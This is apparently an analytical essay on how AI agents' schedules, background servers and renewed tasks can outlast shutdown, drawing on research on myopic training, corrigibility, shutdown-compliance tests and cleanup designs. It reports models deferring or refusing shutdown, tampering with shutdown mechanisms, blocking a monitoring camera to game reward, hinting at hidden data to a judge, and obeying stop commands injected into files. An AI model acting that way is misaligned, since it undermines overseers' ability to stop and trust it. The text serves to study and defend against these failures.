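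METR's figure gives some indication of how much a single scheduled run could get done. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. This is a problem for unattended schedules, because a model could be skilled enough to keep a job running for a year, repairing whatever breaks, and still be poor at deciding whether the job is worth running.

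### How long a renewable task lasts

Claude Code deletes a recurring session task after seven days. Anthropic advises users who need longer to cancel the task and create it again, and the model has tools for both. If a user writes "keep this check going until the launch" and the launch is repeatedly postponed, the model could therefore keep the check running past seven days by recreating the task.

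A simple model shows how much renewal can add. Call each seven-day life of the task a run, even though the check may fire many times within it, and suppose that each run arranges a successor with probability *p*. The first run always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of runs is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

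If *p* is 0.9, the task runs ten times on average, over 70 days. If *p* is 0.99, it runs a hundred times on average, over 700 days.

| Chance of renewal (*p*) | Average life | Half of tasks have ended by | Chance of lasting more than 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14 days | 7 days | Practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 70 days | 49 days | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 700 days | 483 days | 59% |
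| 0.999 | 19 years | 13 years | 95% |

The formula also appears in reinforcement learning, where a developer often multiplies each future reward by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. The weights on successive steps are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, and they add up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent with γ = 0.99 in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. One can also read γ as the probability that the task continues for another step, which makes the two calculations identical.

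The developer chooses γ for training, while *p* depends on the prompts, the harness and the agent's habits once people are using it. An agent trained with γ = 0 gives no weight to anything beyond its next step, but it can still renew a task 99 times out of 100 if each run's prompt includes an instruction to do so.

The last rows of the table suggest that making an agent more reliable also prolongs tasks that people have forgotten to cancel. When an agent's failure rate at following "keep this going" falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, those tasks last ten times as long.

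An expiry limits tasks that everyone, including the agent, has forgotten. If the agent may renew a task, it can keep the task running indefinitely unless the platform caps renewals or requires a person to approve them.

Claude Code's self-paced loops show how two such rules can interact. Each iteration has to schedule the next one. Suppose the model waits an hour each time and fails to reschedule once in a hundred iterations. Without a safeguard, the loop would last about a hundred iterations, or four days. But Claude Code adds one fallback wake-up after a lapse, so the loop ends by accident only if the model fails to reschedule twice in a row. If the lapses are independent, that takes about 10,000 iterations on average, or more than a year. These loops also expire after seven days, so a loop that isn't stopped deliberately would almost always run until it expires.

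### Where the renewal model breaks down

The calculation assumes that every task has the same *p*, but real tasks will differ. If half of them have no chance of renewal and the other half have a renewal chance of 0.99, the average chance is just under 0.5, for which the formula gives a life of 14 days. The true average is about 354 days, because the persistent half accounts for almost all of the running time. The median task lasts only a week, so an operator who looked only at the median would miss the long-running tasks.

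It also assumes that a run leaves at most one successor. If a run can leave several, the average number of successors replaces *p*, and once that average reaches 1 the expected total is infinite. For example, if each run has a 60% chance of leaving two successors and a 40% chance of leaving none, the average is 1.2, and there is a one-in-three chance that the tasks never stop on their own. A cap on active tasks, such as Claude Code's 50 per session, would at least stop the growth.

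The basic formula also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the owner looks at the task list before each renewal and has a 20% chance of deleting the task, the chance of continuing falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792. The average life drops from 700 days to 34. In this example, even a careless weekly check affects the task's average life more than a large change in the agent's reliability would, provided the task appears on the list.

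These values of *p* are illustrative. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study rarely scheduled work unprompted, so *p* is probably low unless the agent has instructions to continue the work, from a user or in a stored prompt.

### Continuing a plan or repeating a prompt

A scheduled task can run for 700 days without the agent pursuing any goal that lasts that long. A nightly instruction to "run the tests and report failures" starts afresh each time and needs nothing from earlier runs. In a migration of a large codebase, however, each later run needs a record of which files have been converted, which approach was abandoned and why, and what to do next.

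That knowledge can reach the later run in several ways. The stored prompt can contain it, but the prompt goes out of date unless someone rewrites it. An agent with write access can rewrite it itself, as OpenClaw's agent does with its scratch. Claude Code's `loop.md` could presumably be used the same way, though Claude Code reads only 25,000 bytes of it. Notes in files can hold more, but the agent has to find and trust them in the next run. A resumed transcript preserves the most, at least until the harness summarises it.

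*Quine*, the harness that Ke built out of Unix processes, shows that a successor may need little from the agent it replaces. As its context window fills up, the agent can use the Unix operation `exec` to replace its program with a fresh copy inside the same process. The conversation is lost, but the process ID, the environment variables and any open input stream survive. By default, the new copy also receives the original instruction again. Before calling `exec`, the agent saves any other information for the new copy in the environment variables or a file.

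Ke tried this on a search task in which the agent had to find, for example, the sixth short essay about distance in a very long conversation. The agent replaced itself 9 times for an input of 178,000 tokens and about 12 times for one of 279,000. One of its handover notes had only three entries: the number of essays found so far, the position in the text and some partial content. Because the input stream stayed open, each new copy carried on reading where the last had stopped. The agent succeeded on all eight inputs, while loading the whole text into one context window failed on five, including all three long ones.

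Ke presents these runs as a demonstration, and eight inputs are too few to establish a success rate. They do suggest that the handovers were fairly reliable. If each replacement had a one-in-ten chance of losing track of the work, the two runs with about 21 replacements between them would both have succeeded only 11% of the time. But counting essays is easy to hand over because the state of the work fits in a few lines, and the reasons behind a design decision may not.

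In another of Ke's runs, the note listed the process IDs of five child agents that were searching other folders, with a reminder to check their results. Without the note, the new copy would have had no record of these running agents. An administrator watching the machine would see a single process with an unchanged ID, although the model behind it had restarted from an empty conversation a dozen times.

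The renewal model can account for this by adding *q*, the probability that a handover that preserves the task also preserves the plan. If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.9, the task lasts 700 days on average, but the plan lasts only 1/(1 − 0.891), or about nine runs, which is 64 days. For most of its life, such a task repeats a prompt whose purpose is no longer in the notes.

Other developers are trying to raise *q*. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with an agenda of stored commitments, each triggered by the clock or by an event. Each triggered item opens a full session that can draw on long-term memory, notes and summaries of earlier sessions. One recurring item activates a hidden internal agent that organises knowledge, makes plans and sometimes contacts others.

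Their experiments provide some evidence that records from earlier runs help later ones. When they gave a fresh agent the distilled records of previous runs on a benchmark, its mean score rose from 20.6 to 48.4. The records came from the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks. An agent scheduled to do much the same job every Monday would also have records of similar tasks.

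Nie and colleagues call this kind of autonomy "scheduled, explicit, and bounded". Each wake-up has a visible trigger, a record and a place to send its results, but none of these sets an end date for a recurring item.

A plain server can answer requests for years, so its effective horizon may be longer than that of any scheduled agent, but it cannot replan. Likewise, if a company moves its site to a new address, a monitoring script will keep checking the old one, whereas a scheduled agent might notice and adjust. However, anyone can read the script and work out what it will do next year. This is much harder with a stored prompt, because the agent makes new decisions on each run, and the provider may have switched it to a newer model by then.

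### Would a short-sighted agent avoid leaving things running?

Some researchers hope to make agents safer by training them to be myopic, which means optimising their actions only for immediate or near-term reward. Such an agent might still set up lasting processes, even if it gains nothing from what they do next month.

An agent with no interest in next month also has no reason to stop processes that will still be running then. Shutting down a test server takes an extra tool call. If training rewards only whether the tests passed, that call adds no reward, and it may reduce the reward slightly if training also penalises long runs. An indifferent agent would leave the server running, and it would also leave a crontab line without an end date in place.

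The task itself may directly reward an agent for leaving a process running. In the Terminal-Bench service tasks that Agarwal and Jain studied, the grader checked the server after the agent had finished. If a training task worked the same way, its training span would extend to that check, perhaps a minute later. The agent would be rewarded if the server was running then, and the simplest way to ensure that is to start a server that runs indefinitely.

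The argument for myopia is still partly right. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for training agents myopically and shows what this prevents. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions based on their immediate reward plus the expected rewards of everything that follows. MONA replaces those expected later rewards with an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour, but only the kind that makes sense to the overseer in advance.

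In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world has to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode should end when the camera detects a box going in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learns to block the camera with a box, then gets both boxes into the hole for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA doesn't, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and MONA gives the action no credit for the later one. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when a MONA agent picks an action, it has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but none to control later ones.

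A background process can play the same role as the box. A far-sighted agent might plant a script early in a task to interfere with logging, because this would increase its reward at a later step. Training with MONA removes that motive. Myopia therefore helps against processes that an agent sets up to serve its own later reward, but does little about those it leaves behind through indifference or because the task called for them.

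### A lasting process as a single step

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, addresses strategies that need several steps. Its most important limit here, which they acknowledge, is that it can't prevent a single action that is harmful but well rewarded. They therefore recommend steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately and none can have an unacceptably dangerous effect.

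Schedules and background processes make it hard for an overseer to score an agent's individual steps. An agent can install a daemon with one shell command, which takes few tokens and little time, but the daemon may then act a million times. To score that step properly, the overseer has to judge everything the daemon will do. This is manageable for a ten-line script but much harder for a scheduled prompt, since each later run will take many steps of its own.

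If an overseer waits a week to see whether the leftover process caused trouble and only then sets the score, the agent could learn to game that score. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment where a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan. When they based approval for the rewrite on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide, the cheating returned. The agent learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy picked up the hint. Waiting would also lengthen the training span to a week, which gives the agent a reason to influence what the overseer sees during that time.

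An overseer who has seen many forgotten cron jobs could give a lower approval score to any schedule without an end date. The agent would then learn to add end dates without any concern of its own for the future.

### Can short training produce long-term goals?

This section has so far assumed that an agent trained for the short term cares only about the short term. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA doesn't guarantee this. It removes an incentive for far-sighted behavior, but a model can still behave that way even if its training never directly encouraged it.

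Carlsmith gives two reasons why a model trained on short tasks might develop goals that extend beyond them. First, the reward might not favour short-term goals over long-term ones. If training rewards collecting gold coins within ten minutes, a model that wants as many coins as possible in that time will do well, but so may one that wants as many as possible over all time. Second, goals may lack time limits by default. A model that learns to want a maths problem solved doesn't necessarily stop wanting this after the five minutes it was given.

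If the long-term goal leads the model to give up reward within the episode, training will push against that goal. Carlsmith imagines a model that gets no reward because it spends its five minutes writing to the world about the importance of the problem instead of solving it. But a model that leaves a process running usually gives up almost no reward within the episode, so this pressure would be weak. A model whose goal was to get coins over all time could collect its ten minutes' worth and start a coin-collecting script before the episode ends.

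Carlsmith also points out that a model may measure time in units such as clicks or tokens rather than hours. During training it might learn to finish within a hundred clicks, for example, and it is unclear how such a budget translates into hours. Background work makes the translation even less certain. A model that plans over its next fifty tool calls might be planning five minutes ahead, or just over two days if each call sleeps for an hour between checks. Developers who limit an agent to fifty calls may therefore wrongly believe they have also limited its time.

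Even the training span can be longer than its designers intend. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied learning systems that can change the inputs they will receive later. In one of their tests, as Carlsmith reports, an agent chooses each day between taking one point for itself and giving ten points to the next day's agent. If training treats each day separately, the agent should take the point, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did. Q-learning, which tracks the average reward that has followed each action, sometimes gave a different result even though it was set to ignore future days. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, three learned to take the point and two chose to give almost 90% of the time. This is probably because an agent that usually gives has usually also received ten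 points from the day before, which raises the average reward for giving.

An agent that works in the same folder every day is in a similar position, because whatever today's run leaves there helps or hinders tomorrow's. If a company trains on such runs, it may reward agents for helping later runs even if it scores each day separately, and leaving a useful process running would be one way to help. Krueger and colleagues warn that seemingly harmless changes to a learning algorithm can expose a hidden incentive. Wiping the machine between training runs, including its processes and schedules, would remove most of the opportunity to influence later runs.

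### Rewarding cleanup within the episode

If indifference is the main problem, a developer can fix much of it without making the agent care about the distant future. When the agent says it has finished, the grader could list the processes, crontab lines and scheduled tasks, compare them with those from before the task, and deduct reward for any additions the request didn't call for. The check takes place within the episode, so even an agent that cares only about the current episode would have a reason to clean up.

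A grader that penalizes leftover processes would have to account for what the user requested, or the agent will learn to kill servers that people want. Training could use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the user asks for the service to stay up. The grader would also need to check for schedules outside the machine, such as those in a provider's cloud, because a process list doesn't show them and an agent that loses reward for visible leftovers may learn to put them where the grader doesn't check.

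## Does shutting down an agent also end what it started?

Shutting down an agent often leaves part of its work running, because the servers and schedules it set up don't depend on it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described a version of this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), before language-model agents existed. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

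### The requirement on successors

Soares and colleagues study a simplified agent that has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected score. They want a scoring rule that meets five conditions, which Nayebi (2026) restates in more recent work on corrigibility:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
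3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It creates subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The second and third conditions pull against each other. If the agent scores less for shutting down than for carrying on, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If it scores more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. One proposed solution, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes both cases worth the same. Let *N* be the score for the normal task and *S* the score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets *N*. If somebody does, it gets *S* + *f*, where

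*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses).

This removes the agent's motive to cause or prevent a button press, but it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose the agent can launch a server that ignores the button, with *N* = 10 and *S* = 0, or spend a moment connecting the server to the button, with *N* = 9.9 and *S* = 100. If somebody presses the button, the first option scores 0 + (10 − 0) = 10 and the second scores 100 + (9.9 − 100) = 9.9, so the agent launches the server that ignores the button for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does this however small the gain and however badly the shutdown goes. An earlier version of the technique avoids this failure, but the agent then acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

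Telling an agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour above all else doesn't work, because it might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that everything it built would stop if asked. Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort an agent should spend on this.

Language-model agents don't maximise an explicit score when they work, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The requirement is still a useful standard, although it's harder to apply to a server or a scheduled task than to a second agent.

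A plain server can't understand a request, so it meets the requirement if a stop command reaches and ends it. The agent is responsible for launching the server in a way that makes this possible.

If a schedule wakes the same session, the next run normally has the shutdown request in its history, but the scheduled prompt arrives after that request. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, a later instruction overrides an earlier one with the same authority, so a model could read the scheduled prompt as permission to start again. OpenAI also tells models to assume, when in doubt, that earlier context still matters, so a model could instead follow the shutdown request. It would be safer for the harness to cancel the schedule when it accepts the shutdown request.

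Work is harder to stop when a schedule starts a fresh session for each run. A new run would probably stop if someone asked, but it has no record of the shutdown and nobody repeats the request, so the work continues. The scheduler has to apply the shutdown to later runs, for example by checking a stop flag before it calls the model.

### One agent, five ways to stop it

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on a workstation to maintain a website. The agent has a self-paced loop in an open session, a test server running as a background command, a cloud task that reviews errors every morning, and a crontab line that starts Claude Code every night. The table shows what each way of stopping the agent does, based on documentation from late 2026. The results for the crontab line, and for the server when the machine shuts down, follow from how Unix works.

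| What the agent set up | Interrupt it with Esc | Exit the session | Delete the chat | Disable Claude Code's scheduler | Destroy the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced loop | Ends if it is waiting for its next run; unknown during a run | Ends | Unknown | Ends | Ends |
| Background server | Continues | Ends | Unknown | Continues | Ends |
| Cloud schedule | Continues | Continues | Pauses in ChatGPT; unknown in Claude Code | Continues | Continues |
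| Crontab line | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends |

None of the five ways of shutting down the agent stops everything it started. Even destroying the machine leaves the cloud schedule running, with whatever access the developer gave it. If the developer restores the disk from a backup, the crontab line returns too.

Interrupting an agent ends the least of what it started. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc interrupts Claude Code's current turn, and Claude Code then immediately sends any messages the user had queued, so one key press can end one piece of work and start another. In agent view, Anthropic says, Esc only returns the user to the shell. Anthropic also says that since version 2.1.295, leaving an idle background session with Ctrl+C also keeps a waiting self-paced loop alive, so the user has to press Esc first to stop it.

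The "Ends" entry for the server on exit is also correct only if the cleanup works. Li and colleagues found that a process can keep running after it is reported as stopped, although Anthropic now says that stopping a task from the `/tasks` list also ends processes that detached from its shell.

The developer disables the scheduler by setting an environment variable. A program normally receives its environment variables when it starts, so the developer will probably have to restart Claude Code. Restarting would also end the server, but only because it closes the session.

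Deleting a ChatGPT conversation pauses its task. OpenAI notes that this doesn't delete a shared link to the task, so someone else could still use the link to schedule a new copy. Deleting the task leaves the conversation in place.

The order of the shutdown steps matters. If the developer kills the server first, the nightly run may restart it. It makes more sense to stop the running session, then remove the cloud task and the crontab line, and then look for leftover processes. A check after the next scheduled time would catch anything the developer missed.

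### Testing whether agents agree to stop

Most of these steps happen outside the model. Shutdown evaluations mainly test how the model responds to a request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do this at scale. They cut off a trajectory (a recording of an agent's messages and tool results) at some point, insert a shutdown request, and ask a model what it does next. Any recording will do, so they can make new tests without designing new tasks.

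The requests came in six scenarios:

- A direct request to stop now.
- An emergency halt ordered by a human overseer.
- A production incident that needs the agent's resources.
- A shutdown signal from a scheduler.
- A notice that the team has cancelled the task.
- A warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget.

The agent could answer `TERMINATE` to stop, `DEFER` to postpone, `REJECT` to refuse, or `VALIDATE` to check the request's digital signature before deciding. The signature matters because text that tells an agent to stop could come from its operator or an attacker.

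The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bug fixes), Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They planned 63,000 tests, using six scenarios and ten positions for each recording. A model failed to comply if it deferred, refused or tried to continue the task.

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Agreed to stop, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance with no signature check, Terminal-Bench |
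|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% | 23.0% |

The non-compliance and stop rates don't add up to 100% because some replies counted as neither. Fable 5, for example, never failed to comply on Terminal-Bench, but 6.1% of its replies there registered no decision. These replies were mostly empty or malformed, or showed neither a valid stop nor further work.

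Non-compliance also varied widely between scenarios, which a single average doesn't show. Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-incident requests on Terminal-Bench and 18% of the direct requests on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, 61% of all non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the signature, so doubts about the sender can't explain all of the non-compliance. Some models' replies stated a preference for finishing the task first. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the tokens ran out.

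The results without a signature check are harder to judge. The researchers also hid the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The agent should have ignored these halts, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A stranger can easily switch off a model that obeys every request to stop. A stranger could also halt scheduled runs by forging a stop flag that they all read, so the flag would need protection too.

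Models may also behave better because they recognise the test. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as very likely to be evaluations even before the shutdown request appeared. They were much less sure about SWE-chat, so the stronger models' lower non-compliance rates there are somewhat more reassuring.

### What agreement to stop leaves untested

Biyani and colleagues note that a `TERMINATE` reply "does not establish a lasping process shutdown". They replayed recorded sessions, blocked every command the models proposed, and interrupted no live processes, so there was no server or schedule for them to find afterwards. A model that answers `TERMINATE` has agreed to stop working, but its reply doesn't end a server that appears forty messages earlier in the recording or remove tomorrow's scheduled run.

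The scoring can count cleanup as resistance. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, if a model's first reply is a command to kill its own test server, that counts as continuing the task. Using `DEFER` to ask for a minute to clean up also counts as non-compliance. This is reasonable when the request is to terminate immediately, but a model trained to score well on this test could learn to abandon whatever it had started.

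Schlatter and colleagues (2026), as described by Biyani and colleagues, found that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This is a more serious kind of resistance, but the test checks whether the shutdown happens, and a successful shutdown could still leave processes running. Li and colleagues did inspect the process table, but their stop test used a script in place of the model and stopped only one task.

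In a fuller test combining these approaches, a live agent would start a server and add a crontab line in a container, and the tester would then tell it to stop. The tester would inspect the processes and schedules from outside, then again after the next scheduled time. Some versions should include a service that the user wants to keep, since otherwise an agent could pass by killing everything.

### Cleanup rules

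In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a software layer that manages agents roughly as an operating system manages programs. It would give each agent a lasting identity, separate from any one process. When an agent ends, the layer would apply fixed cleanup rules, such as canceling tool calls in progress, revoking the agent's access tokens, closing its sessions and writing a final audit record. If the system can't cancel a call, it should record an action that compensates for it, or a limited plan for repairing the damage.

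Revoking access is probably the most useful of these rules for schedules. If the developer in the earlier example revokes the login that the nightly crontab line uses, cron will still start Claude Code, but its request to the model will fail. This works even if nobody remembers the crontab line. It doesn't stop the test server, which needs no login, and it breaks anything else that uses the same login, including work the developer wants to keep. Giving each agent its own credentials would limit the damage, but there would be more credentials to manage.

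Compensation also takes work, because someone has to decide in advance how to reverse each kind of action, for example by refunding a payment. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be reversed. Sharma and Shah present a design rather than a tested system, so it's unclear how well these rules would work when several calls fail at once.

### A register that the agent can't edit

Cleaning up after an agent requires a list of what it started. The harness could keep this list outside the agent's control, with an entry for every process, schedule and helper agent. Each entry would include who asked for the item, how to stop it, and whether it should outlast the session. When someone shuts down the agent, a separate program would work through the list and check that each item had ended.

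Parts of this idea already appear in published designs. Sharma and Shah call for an append-only record of every action, to which the system can add entries but not change old ones. OpenAI suggests a structured record of what an agent may do, with fields for its permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost. It also advises agents to document their actions and explain how to reverse them. An agent's own notes are weaker evidence than a register the harness writes, because the agent may omit an entry.

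The main difficulty is keeping the register complete. A tool that creates cloud tasks can easily add each one to the register. But an agent with a shell can run a script that edits the crontab, and the harness receives only the command that started the script. The harness would have to compare the machine's crontabs, services and processes before and after each session, or block the agent from changing them except through registered tools. The comparison may also flag changes the user made during the session, and blocking direct changes makes the shell less useful.

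Old entries in a register can also be dangerous, because Unix reuses process IDs. A cleanup program that relies on last month's entry could kill an unrelated program. Recording each process's start time along with its ID would prevent most such mistakes. A register is probably still worth the trouble, because it also helps with ordinary tasks such as finding out why a port is busy.

### Leases and fresh consent

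A lease would handle schedules and processes that nobody remembers to stop. It lets each one run until a set date, after which a program outside the agent ends it. Only a person can renew the lease. This condition matters most because an agent that can renew its own tasks can keep them running almost indefinitely, as in the renewal model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly requires every agreed scope of work to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any helper agents must work within the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully follow the document, and a rule for models can't stop a server that runs without one. Sharma and Shah's design could enforce a lease in code, because each permission can be limited to a set period. A scheduled task might still start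 after that period, but its tool calls would fail.

Leases burden the people who have to renew them. Suppose an owner has to renew each lease once a month and remembers 98% of the time. A needed service would then have a 0.98¹², or about 78%, chance of surviving twelve renewals, so more than one in five would lapse within a year. People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without reading, which OpenAI gives as a reason not to ask for confirmation of trivial actions. It would help with both problems to give harmless jobs longer leases and jobs that can spend money or delete data shorter ones, and to send a few reminders before a lease ends.

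When a user reopens an old session, the harness could show each saved schedule and ask whether to restart it, as Li and colleagues suggest. Claude Code already does something similar after some crashes. Anthropic says that if a background session's process is down when its self-paced loop is due, the loop stops and the transcript later shows a notice. The user then has to reply and ask Claude to continue.

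Asking the user to approve a scheduled task again after a restart takes only a few seconds when the user is there. If the machine restarts at 2 a.m., nobody can answer, and a needed check may stay off until morning or longer. Asking also makes less sense for crontab jobs, since people often use crontab because they want the job to survive a restart.

### Stopping an agent without stopping a needed service

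All these proposals can do harm if they take effect too abruptly. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to shut down while it is putting up a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days after the shutdown order. They conclude that shutdown is hard even to define for such an agent.

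Killing a database halfway through a migration can leave it unusable, and shutting down a server that began as a test may cut off customers who now use it. OpenAI advises models to prepare for an abrupt stop before they take irreversible actions, by backing up the current state and doing a dry run. This helps only if the agent prepared before anyone knew a shutdown was coming.

A better approach might be to separate the agent's decisions from the services people use. In the earlier example, the loop, the cloud task and the crontab line all start a model, so an emergency stop could pause all three. The test server makes no decisions, so it could stay up while the developer checks the register and chooses whether to keep it. But a script that restarts a website every minute also contains no model, yet it still acts on the world and may be the cause of the trouble. The stop should therefore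 pause scripts like that too, and leave up only the services that someone has marked as needed. If nobody claims the test server before its lease runs out, the system can send it a terminate signal and give it time to finish its open requests.
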